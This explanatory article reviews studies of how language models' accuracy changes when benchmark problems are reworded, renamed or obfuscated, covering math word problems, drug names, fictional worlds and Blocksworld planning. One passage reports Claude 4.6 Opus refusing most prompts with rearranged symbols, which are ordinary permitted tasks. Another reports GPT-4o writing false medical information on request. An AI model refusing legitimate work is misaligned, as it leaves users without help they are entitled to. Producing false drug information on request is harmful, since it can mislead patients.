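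| Variants | Average accuracy drop (points) | Configurations with a significant drop (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrases | 1.17 | 0 |
| New story: all 685 that passed the quality checks | 2.29 | 11 |
| New story: 300 left by the medium difficulty filter | 4.02 | 14 |
| New story: 111 left by the strictest difficulty filter | 12.00 | 14 |

The drop of 2.29 points is the fairest estimate of how much a new story lowers scores, because the difficulty filters favour harder variants. Newer models did not always have smaller drops. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 lost 1.4 points, which was not significant, and GPT-5.1 lost 2.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.2 points, and the older Llama 3.1 405B lost 4.8.

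Part of the remaining drop comes from changes in difficulty. In one version of a problem, Arjun goes to a store with $1,100, buys 4 crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left. The answer is 1,088 pretzels. In another version, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same two prices and had 1% of her money left as change. Singh and colleagues note that the percentage version is often harder for models, since it takes an extra conversion. It is also ambiguous, because if Priya really spent $1,100, she bought 1,099 of the $1 baskets.

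Rewriting a problem can also remove an ambiguity. One original problem is to calculate how much Watson earned in April from a weekly schedule, but it doesn't specify how many weeks to count. The models did better on a variant that specifies four weeks.

Llama 4 Maverick showed a clear sign of recall on a problem whose rewrite had accidentally changed a number. In the original, someone has 15 litres of peach drink that is four-sixths water, spills 6 litres, and adds the rest to 20 litres of grape drink that is two-fifths water. The mixture contains 14 litres of water. The rewrite made the peach drink 60% water, which changes the answer to 13.4. The model still answered 14, and multiplied the remaining 9 litres of peach drink by 2/3, a fraction that is not in the rewrite. Singh and colleagues found this case during quality filtering, and although it is only one example, it is hard to explain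 without a memory of the original.

Singh and colleagues also rewrote questions from three benchmarks outside grade-school mathematics and tested two models on them. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on schedule questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a popular set from 2022, but not on a set from late 2025. They suggest that the models may have memorised the older questions. However, the rewritten schedule question they print as an example has no correct option. It asks for the period that covers both a restaurant's happy hour, from 2pm to 5pm, and its dinner service, from 5pm to 10pm. The answer marked correct is 2pm to 8pm, but the full period is 2pm to 10pm.

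### Changing the layout

Reformatting a problem without changing its words seems to have little effect on most models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 818 reformatted versions and 573 paraphrases of the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The changes ranged from slight to severe, and at every level all four models kept at least 80% of their original accuracy on both kinds of test.

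Golsefid also calculated an average that gives more weight to larger changes in the text. By this measure, OpenAI's o4-mini got 98.5% on the reformatted problems, compared with 98.0% on the originals. GPT-4o mini's score fell the most, from 89.3% to 81.2%, though adding irrelevant sentences lowered its score more.

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses much stranger layouts. A program applies 13 fixed rules to the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Some rules change words, for example by inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or by replacing terms with their opposites and supplying a glossary. Others reverse the order of the words or letters, interleave two problems, or write the text into a grid along a winding path. For every rule except "not not", the prompt explains the rule and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it.

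GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped by only 3% and 8% on average. Claude 4.6 Opus dropped by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to bypass its rules. The five models with downloadable weights were less robust. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B dropped by 53% on average and Qwen3-30B by 47%. They did fairly well on the word substitutions but often failed on the grids and the scrambled text.

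Golikov and colleagues argue that the difficulty stays constant because a person with pen and paper could undo each change. But undoing it is an extra task, and a model can make mistakes in it before starting the mathematics. Models read text in chunks that are often whole words, and scrambling the letters breaks these up. If a model restored each symbol correctly 99.9% of the time, it would restore a 300-symbol problem without mistakes only 74% of the time, and a single wrong digit can change the answer.

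Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems in one grid layout, where the text ran back and forth along the rows, but 65% in another, where the same text ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from the decoding or its effect on the later reasoning.

Decoding also leaves the model less room for its solution. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On a task with the text arranged around a rectangle, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems.

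Models can do worse on a problem when they have a lot of work to do before it, even if nothing is scrambled. The team gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five models with downloadable weights did worse on that problem than when they received it alone. Part of the drop on scrambled problems may therefore come from the length of the decoding. A tester could measure how much comes from decoding errors by scoring the restored text separately from the answer.

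### Sentence complexity and internal drift

One proposed reason models fail on harmlessly reworded problems is that they match sentence structures to familiar solution methods. In an example from *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025), a dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet, and Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far when she holds a gemstone. The question is how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. A model answered 1,200 feet, the length of the throw, but gave the correct answer of 200 feet when the same problem was written in simpler sentences.

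The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave each problem a complexity score, adapted from a theory of how people process sentences. On GSM8K, all five models failed more often on problems with higher scores. The problems Qwen failed had an average score of 29.0, compared with 23.9 for those it solved. However, the score includes a count of nouns, names, numbers and verbs that isn't adjusted for length. Longer problems therefore tend to score higher, and they often need more steps, so the correlation doesn't show that sentence structure causes the failures.

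Williamson and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each problem the tested model had failed so that its structure resembled that of a solved one. This raised GSM8K accuracy by 4 to 12 points. They didn't rewrite the solved problems, so accuracy could only rise. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary paraphrases would also have turned some of the failures into correct answers. A fair test would apply both kinds of rewriting to every problem and compare the resulting accuracies.

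Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked for the cause inside three models of similar size. Changing only the format of the numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 40% of the pairs of original and altered problems for Qwen2.5, 44% for Llama 3 and 63% for Mistral. These rates look too high, because Mistral must have solved at least 63% of the originals, yet Williamson and colleagues measured a Mistral model of the same size at 48% on GSM8K. The versions and prompts may differ, but Han and colleagues report neither the accuracy on the originals nor the number of wrong answers that became right.

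A language model processes text through a series of layers. Han and colleagues estimated what each model would output if it stopped after each layer, and compared these estimates for the original problem and its variant. The difference remained small when the answer stayed correct but grew across the layers when it became wrong. At layer 4 of Mistral, the difference was 1.7 times as large when the answer became wrong as when it stayed correct, and by the last layer it was 9.9 times as large.

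A large difference at the last layer is almost inevitable when the final answers differ, so this growth may describe the failure without explaining it. It also predicts failure only weakly. Given one pair that failed and one that did not, a measure of how steadily the difference grew would identify the failed pair 68% of the time for Mistral and less than 60% of the time for the other two models, compared with 50% for guessing.

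A more direct experiment copied internal values from the model's processing of the original problem into its processing of the variant. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama 3, but in only three for Mistral and none for Qwen2.5. Researchers can therefore find and alter places in Llama 3 through which wording affects the answer. In the other two models, the causes of failure may be more spread out, or this method may miss them.

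### Weak, mid-sized and frontier models

Grouping the models in MathRobust-LV by size shows that the average drop does not shrink steadily as models grow:

| Models | Number | Average accuracy drop (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 billion parameters | 5 | 4.7 | 3.2 gained to 11.5 lost |
| About 4 to 8 billion | 13 | 2.1 | 2.8 gained to 6.1 lost |
| About 15 to 70 billion | 11 | 2.1 | 0.3 gained to 5.1 lost |
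| Claude, Gemini and GPT models | 5 | 2.1 | 0.2 gained to 3.5 lost |

Weak models often change their answers when the wording changes, but the overall effect ranges from a small gain to a loss of more than ten points. All four models that solved fewer than half of the originals improved on the variants. The weakest models can also appear stable because they ignore the question. Six of the models that Lunardi and colleagues tested had almost identical scores, between 22% and 27%, on every benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option number. Less accurate models tended to be more consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters, while accuracy and consistency rose together among the larger ones.

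Mid-sized models usually score a few points lower on reworded problems. The drop does not shrink between 4 and 70 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone does not remove it. However, these models also differ in their later training, which can affect how consistently they answer paraphrases.

The strongest models in these tests typically lost between zero and three points when the wording or story changed. Extra steps and errors in the altered problems could explain most of that loss, so it is weak evidence that these models depend on familiar wording. A small loss does not rule out recall, because a remembered answer is still correct when only the wording or story changes. Llama 4 Maverick's answer to the drinks problem, for example, stood out only because the rewrite had accidentally changed a number.

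## Does it matter what the people and objects in a problem are called?

In simple word problems, such as the one about Nora, Sam and Lena's apples, renaming the people seems to matter little. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models handled new names in GSM-Symbolic better than new numbers. The names of objects, drugs and places can matter more, because a model may have learned something about the thing itself.

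A new name can lower accuracy in three ways. It can remove a memorised cue, if the model has stored the problem or its answer together with the old name. It can remove useful background knowledge, as when a problem asks how many legs four "wugs" have instead of four dogs, which nobody could answer. It can also make who has what harder to track, for example if Nora, Sam and Lena become Lena, Lina and Lana. Only the first suggests that the model had memorised the problem, because a person would also do worse without the background knowledge, and probably with three similar names.

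### From apples to alien gemstones

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, replaced nouns that should not affect the answer, such as the names of people and animals, in GSM8K problems. They used GPT-4o mini to make the replacements and instructed it to keep the sentence structure and the mathematical relationships. All seven models they tested scored lower on the altered problems. The drops ranged from 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 10.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B, which fell from 92.3% to 81.9%. GPT-4o fell from 86.7% to 79.5%.

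They also gave two of the models replacements at three levels of strangeness:

| Replacement for "apple" | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original problem) | 54.7% | 83.5% |
| Banana | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Elephant | 48.0% | 78.1% |
| Alien gemstone | 44.0% | 70.7% |

The steady decline suggests that the models depend on familiar objects, but the stranger versions also contain more changes. At the elephant level, GPT-4o mini was also allowed to replace verbs, turning "eat fruit" into "drink coke". At the gemstone level, it was told to replace as many words as possible. Each replacement could introduce an error into the problem, and Zhao and colleagues don't report checking these variants by hand.

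Automatic renaming often goes wrong. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) replaces culturally specific names and items in GSM8K. GPT-4o found everything that needed replacing in only about three quarters of the questions that annotators checked, and a single missed item can make a question inconsistent. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) adapts word problems for speakers of low-resource languages, using a program that sometimes misidentified organisations named after people as the people.

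Other results suggest that faulty variants explain part of the drop. When Singh and colleagues gave GSM8K problems entirely new stories, almost a third of the rewrites failed their quality checks, and models lost only 2.3 points on average on the rest. They tested different and mostly newer models, but it would be surprising if changing a few nouns did more harm than changing the whole story. The grading may also have been unreliable. GPT-4o mini scored 71.3% on the original problems, but 89.3% when Golsefid tested it on a hundred problems from the same benchmark.

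Zhao and colleagues also ran two tests on multiple-choice questions. In one, they had GPT-4o lengthen some answer options without adding hints. On MMLU, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 60.3% to 89.0% when the correct option was longer and fell to 36.3% when a wrong option was. GPT-4o's accuracy changed less, rising from 85.2% to 89.7% in the first case and falling to 83.3% in the second. The team read 100 of the lengthened questions and found only one whose meaning had changed, so the small model seems to use length as a cue.

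The other test turned each question into two true-or-false judgements, one on the correct answer and one on a wrong answer. A model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, as it would with four options. GPT-4o's score fell from 84.7% to 59.5%. This is weaker evidence of reliance on superficial cues, because the new task is also harder for a model that isn't sure of the answer. Such a model can choose the most plausible of four options, but it can't compare them when it sees only one at a time.

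### Two names for the same drug

Replacing a name with another name for the same thing avoids some of these problems. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with medical exam questions in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. They replaced generic drug names, such as ibuprofen, with brand names, such as Advil, to create a dataset called RABBITS. Two physicians removed questions that the change had made ambiguous or inconsistent, which left 378 questions from the MedQA benchmark and 348 from the MedMCQA benchmark.

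Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average when the questions used drugs' brand names. Llama 3 70B, for example, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The figures for models tested through their developers' servers are harder to trust, since GPT-3.5 scored 97% on the original questions, well above GPT-4o. The larger models answered fewer questions correctly with brand names even though they matched brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy in a separate quiz.

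Gallifant and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised test questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks, and estimated that it contained 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of those in MedMCQA. Yet the new names reduced the models' accuracy more on MedMCQA. If the new names had mainly stopped the models from recalling answers, the loss should have been larger on MedQA, where they had more to recall.

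Loss of background knowledge explains the average drop better. The median generic name in the study appears about 137,000 times in Dolma and the median brand name about 700 times, so models are trained on much less text about drugs under their brand names. A generic name can also show what type of drug it is. The ending of atenolol shows that it is a beta blocker, but its brand name, Tenormin, has no such ending.

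In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on these endings. They invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and asked ten models what each drug was. The models often chose the definition that fitted the ending, even though one option was that the drug didn't exist. In the multiple-choice test, larger general-purpose models did this more than smaller ones. Reasoning before answering made models more cautious.

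The team then replaced the beginning, the ending or both in the names of 653 real drugs to find out which part a model was using. Ai2, which develops Olmo, reports in its summary *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that Olmo 3 showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs and seemed to rely on the ending for another 12–18%. Using brand names for the second group would remove most of the information the model had to work with.

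RABBITS also offers some evidence of memorised cues, from models with extra medical training. One such version of Llama 3 8B scored 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the standard model. When brand names replaced the generic drug names, the scores fell to 70% and 53%. The medical version's lead shrank from 25 points to 17, so eight points of it depended on the generic names. That version may have trained on the test questions or very similar ones, though medical training texts that mostly use generic names could have the same effect.

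A model that can identify two names as equivalent may still fail to use that information. In *When helpfulness backfires*, GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests to write false information that treated a brand-name drug and its generic equivalent as different drugs, probably partly because it tends to do what users ask.

### One person under several names

The drug questions combine recall with clinical reasoning. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested recall alone by asking for the same fact under different names. They took the names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Their dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts and 15,888 alternative names, including pseudonyms, abbreviations, spelling variants and common mistakes.

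All 13 models sometimes gave a correct answer under one name and a wrong one under another. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but gave his job as actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also wrongly gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II. The models were most consistent when only spelling or punctuation changed, and least consistent with aliases and abbreviations.

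Nishida and colleagues also counted how often names appeared in the training data of ten of the models. Accuracy rose with the number of times a person or thing appeared under any name, even after they controlled for how often the name in the question appeared. When the question used an alternative name, accuracy usually rose with the frequency of that name as well. These relationships were weak, with partial correlations below 0.2, but they suggest that models partly share facts between names instead of storing a separate copy under each.

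A new name can therefore keep a model from recalling a fact it has learned. If a reasoning problem depends on that fact, the model may fail because it lacks the information, even if it could do the reasoning.

### Real and invented worlds

If the problem supplies all the necessary facts, background knowledge should matter less. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason*, using the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. Rules kept the new details consistent, so totals still added up and events stayed in order.

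One question is how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor", an invented country, and the creation of its "Sovereign Pact Stability Council". The fictitious document dates these events to 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11. The original is recognisably about France, which was liberated in 1944 and began its Fifth Republic 14 years later, in 1958.

Some questions have answers that change with the details, as this one does, while others have the same answer in both versions. The table shows the average accuracy drop across the nine models, in percentage points:

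| Type of question | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Requires reasoning | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Requires only finding a stated fact | 5.5 | 1.5 |

On the reasoning questions, the drop was statistically significant for all nine models when the answer changed, but for only three when it stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, lost 7.8 points when the answer changed and 1.7 when it didn't.

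This contrast suggests interference from stored facts. If a model partly recognises the original and mixes in what it remembers, accuracy should fall mainly on the questions whose answers have changed, because what it remembers is now wrong for those questions but still right for the others. If unfamiliar names only made the text harder to follow, or the models had only lost the help of their knowledge about France, accuracy should fall by similar amounts on both kinds of question, since both use the same fictitious document.

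The models' mistakes give this explanation less support. When a model failed a reasoning question whose answer had changed, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Interference could still affect an earlier step. In the France question, for example, a model that used the real date for one of the two events would answer 5 or 20 instead of 14. Olmo 3 7B answered 9, which neither mix-up explains.

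Tighidet and colleagues also kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Familiar names should make the stored facts easier to recall, yet the four models tested this way still gave the real-world answer in only 2% to 3% of their mistakes. Another experiment replaced only some of the details. In six of seven models, accuracy was lowest with 50% to 80% replaced and recovered by less than a point when everything was fictitious. Interference would produce this pattern, because partial replacement puts familiar names alongside false facts, but the recovery is too small to be convincing.

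Comparing questions whose answers change with questions whose answers stay the same has weaknesses too. The two sets contain different questions, and the models' knowledge may have been less useful for the second set. Only the first set needs a new answer key, so mistakes in the key would lower accuracy only on that set. Tighidet and colleagues spent about 200 hours checking and correcting the benchmark, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole drop. But some awkward replacements remain. In the France example, the document describes the council as "a semi-presidential system", which makes sense for a republic but not for a council.

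The drop also doesn't come from names alone. The team tested three models on 400 questions with unchanged answers, replacing either the names or the numbers and dates. New names significantly lowered accuracy only for the version of Olmo 3 that doesn't reason before answering, by 3.8 points. New numbers and dates significantly lowered it only for a Qwen model, by 4.5 points. Longer reasoning didn't remove the disadvantage of fictitious documents either. For GPT-OSS-20B, the overall drop was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort.

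In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) found no such disadvantage when models had all the documents they needed. They generated more than 6,000 linked documents in two versions with the same sentences and facts, one with real names and one with invented names, so that Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became Caleb Ardent. Six models then answered 1,200 questions that combined facts from several documents. Without the documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on the questions with real names and almost zero on those with invented names. With the documents, they did as well or better with the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names can distract models by bringing up stored knowledge.

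The source of the text may explain why the two studies' results conflict. MemoReason's originals are Wikipedia passages that the models have probably seen many times in training, so the models may do better on them partly because they know the passages themselves. In *SynthWorlds*, both versions are newly generated text, and the only familiar parts are the names and dates in one version.

Gu and colleagues also show that real names can help models when information is missing. They had models navigate from one document to another by following links. One model, whose target was the page on the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to related pages, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When models were given only the names of the links, they reached the target 20 to 30 percentage points more often with real names than with invented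 ones.

### Keeping track of who has what

None of these tests isolates the effect of names that are easy to confuse. MemoReason suggests that this effect is small for its documents. If the new names were hard to follow, accuracy should also have fallen on the questions whose answers stayed the same, but it fell by only about 2 points on average, and some of that drop came from the new numbers.

Studies of tracking that don't change names also suggest that capable models usually track things well. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), models with only 410 million parameters followed the states of things in a story about as accurately as people. People did worse as the situation became more complicated, but current models with 70 billion parameters did not.

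However, models may use a fragile method to track objects. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside models as they processed descriptions of objects being put into, moved between and removed from places. The models collected the relevant information at the end, once the question was clear, instead of updating a record after each event. They handled removal by marking the object as gone altogether, not just gone from one place. A model that does this could miss an object that someone takes out of one box and later puts in another.

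A tester could measure how names affect a model's ability to keep track of people by giving the three people in a problem unfamiliar names that are distinct in one variant and similar in another. Neither variant would contain the memorised cue or any useful background knowledge, so a difference in accuracy would show how much harder the similar names are to track.

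## Can models plan when every name has been replaced?

In a planning problem, a tester can replace every meaningful name, including the names of the actions, with an unrelated word or a random string. Researchers call this obfuscation. It changes more of the wording than renaming the people and objects in a word problem does. It suits planning problems because the prompt contains all the rules, so a solver needs no background knowledge. A model should find the same plan under any set of names if it works from the rules, but should fail if it relies on what the words usually mean.

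### Blocksworld and its disguise

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which a hand rearranges towers of blocks on a table. The hand has four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting one down on the table, stacking one block on another, and unstacking a block from another. It can hold only one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top of it.

Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the same puzzle with unrelated words for the actions and facts, so "pick up" becomes "attack". A block with nothing on it has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block in the hand has "pain". To attack an object, the solver needs harmony, and the object must have province and planet. Afterwards the object has pain, and the other three facts are no longer true.

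Suppose C is on A, D is on B, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to put C on D and A on B. In the disguised version, C craves A and D craves B, and the goal is for C to crave D and A to crave B.

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack D from B | Feast D from B |
| 2 | Put down D | Succumb D |
| 3 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 4 | Stack C on D | Overcome C from D |
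| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

No shorter plan exists, because A, C and D all have to move and each move takes two actions. Putting C straight onto D is a tempting mistake, because it achieves half the goal but leaves both blocks on top of B, where A has to go.

Earlier models solved far fewer puzzles in the disguised version. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave several of them 300 four-block puzzles under both sets of names. Accuracy fell from 38% to 0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 40% to 2% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 92% to 18% for GPT-4.1. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, fell from 96% to 35%.

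The two prompts differ in format as well as names. The plain one explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the disguised one lists what each action requires and changes. The list is at least as complete, so the format probably doesn't explain such large drops, but a cleaner test would use the same format for both.

### 360 new tasks with random names

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran such a test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and added newer models in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, or kinds of problem. In Sokoban, for example, an agent pushes boxes around a grid, and in Childsnack it makes sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. They wrote every task in PDDL, a formal language for stating a planning problem's objects, actions, starting position and goal. For the obfuscated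 version, they replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt included solved examples from two other domains. A program called VAL then carried out each plan and rejected any that broke a rule or missed the goal.

| Model | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random strings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
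| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

The test used versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from April and August 2025. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's much better results to its training on problems that require reasoning.

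Because the tasks were new, the models could not have memorised the plans. They could still use knowledge of a domain from their training, such as a standard way to solve Blocksworld. Gemini often used one such method, moving every block to the table and then building the goal from scratch. Replacing the names with random strings tests how much a model needs familiar words to use this knowledge.

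Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer tasks in seven of the eight domains when the names were replaced, so its small drop is probably real. But results from single attempts are noisy. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks with random strings and 35 with normal names.

Renaming has no effect on classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions. Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 of the tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of that when random strings replaced the names. But it needed much more reasoning than with normal names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens.

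### Does recognition explain Gemini's score?

A model might see through the disguise and then use what it knows about the original domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it did this consistently in four domains, which it identified from their structure alone. It never identified the other four. Grouping the tasks by whether Gemini recognised the domain gives these totals:

| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport (Gemini recognised) | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner (Gemini did not recognise) |
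|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

With the names replaced, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks both in domains it recognised and in domains it didn't, a drop of 7% in one group and 5% in the other. If its high score came from recognising domains, it should have lost more where it didn't recognise them. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that Gemini isn't only recalling domains.

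When the names were replaced, GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the four domains that Gemini recognised and 17% in the rest, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Familiar names seem to help most in those four domains, perhaps because puzzles such as Blocksworld and Sokoban are so well known. If Gemini hadn't recognised these domains, it might have lost far more than seven tasks in them. Recognition may explain part of its lead over GPT-5 on the renamed tasks, but it doesn't explain the 134 tasks that Gemini solved in the other domains.

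That conclusion depends on the reasoning Gemini displays. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, point out that Google's public interface provides only a summary of the model's reasoning. Gemini could have recognised a domain without this appearing in the summary.

Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly, testing Gemini 3 Pro on a version rewritten as a problem about a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. The table became a root point, each tower became a chain leading away from it, and the hand became a "transfer node" that could hold one point. In one set of tasks, the model had to build a single tower from blocks buried in separate towers. It solved the original version with over 100 goal blocks. In the graph version, it began to fail occasionally at around 90 and failed consistently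 after 150. This test shows that the model can plan without the physical picture of towers, but it doesn't show whether the model can plan without meaningful names, because the graph's actions have readable names such as "attach" and "detach".

When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest possible plan, whatever the plan's length. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulated the problem step by step. But a fixed routine of uncovering each needed block and then stacking it would also use a constant number of tokens per step, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model was repeating a pattern.

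In a variation where two goal blocks shared each tower, the best plans now required the model to coordinate the two blocks. It still solved about 58% of the tasks, the same share as before, but its valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary. This gives some support to the idea that the model was following a fixed routine, one that still worked but wasn't well suited to the new arrangement.

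### Hard problems and hard names

A planning problem can be difficult because it needs a long plan or because the solver can't understand the vocabulary. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated these causes. They gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 small Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names for actions and facts with meaningless tokens each time.

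The model solved 27 problems with the normal names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same length throughout, so replacing the names must have caused the extra failures. With names replaced, the model still answered every problem, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or that the rules didn't allow at that point.

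Debnath and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate the length of the shortest plan without solving the problem. The best they found, a classical method, assumes that no action ever undoes anything, counts how many rounds of actions each unmet goal would then take, and adds up the counts. On three domains, its ranking of the problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by true plan length. The estimate doesn't depend on names, so it is the same for all five versions of a problem and can't predict the failures that renaming causes.

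Another of their results shows why it matters to compare the same problems before and after renaming. On two separately generated sets of 40, the same model solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. With sets this small, a difference in the difficulty of the problems can hide a large effect of the names and make renaming look harmless.

### Some disguises are much harder than others

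The choice of replacement words makes a big difference. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B on their four-block puzzles under 20 sets of names. With the normal names, it solved 96%.

| Words for "pick up", "put down", "stack", "unstack" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
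| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

QwQ recognised the random-string version in the top row as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions, using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw no such recognition with the other namings they examined, and they suspect that QwQ's training data contained some form of Mystery Blocksworld. If so, the 65% partly measures the model's memory of it.

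Among those, accuracy in the main set of namings ranged from 5% to 47% or 48%. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that a model finds it harder to ignore the usual meanings of words when those meanings fit together, as with gardening terms. But the cooking terms also fit together, and QwQ did about as well with them as with invented words.

Whether the new names contradict the actions they stand for may matter more than whether they fit together coherently. "Release" stands for picking up a block and "grasp" for putting it down, which reverses their usual meanings, and "separate" stands for stacking. In the gardening version, the solver "plants" a block to lift it from the table and "harvests" it to put it back. A person would probably make mistakes with these names too.

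Testing with only one set of replacement words can therefore give a misleading result. On the same puzzles, QwQ lost 91 points when the replacements were gardening terms, but 49 when they were words such as "illuminate" and "silence".

### What changes inside the model

QwQ still solved many of the disguised puzzles, and Kharlapenko and colleagues looked inside it to find out how. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vector depends on the word and on the text before it, so the vector for "attack" can change as the reasoning goes on. They extracted vectors for the renamed actions in four steps:

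1. They chose a layer and a point in the model's reasoning, such as 7,000 tokens in, and found the mentions of an action's name in a short stretch of text before that point.
2. They averaged the vectors at these mentions over many puzzles.
3. They subtracted the average of the vectors for all four actions in that naming. This left what distinguished "attack" from "succumb", "overcome" and "feast".
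4. They averaged the results for the same action across namings. "Attack", "illuminate" and "plant" all stand for "pick up", so this average should keep what the three have in common and lose what is specific to each word.

If r(a, N) is the average vector for action a in naming N, the third and fourth steps are

v(a, N) = r(a, N) − ¼ × (sum of r over the four actions in naming N)

v(a) = average of v(a, N) over all namings.

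They did the same for the words that stand for facts, such as "province".

They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors for the same action under different names became more similar as the reasoning went on, levelling off at around 7,000 tokens. Vectors for different actions remained less similar. At about the same point, the model typically stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into sequences.

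Kharlapenko and colleagues take this to mean that the model builds up a representation of each action's role that no longer depends on its name. But the vectors could converge somewhat even if the model made no use of the similarity, because vectors reflect the surrounding text and words with the same role appear in similar surroundings. For example, the model writes about putting a block somewhere soon after it writes about lifting it.

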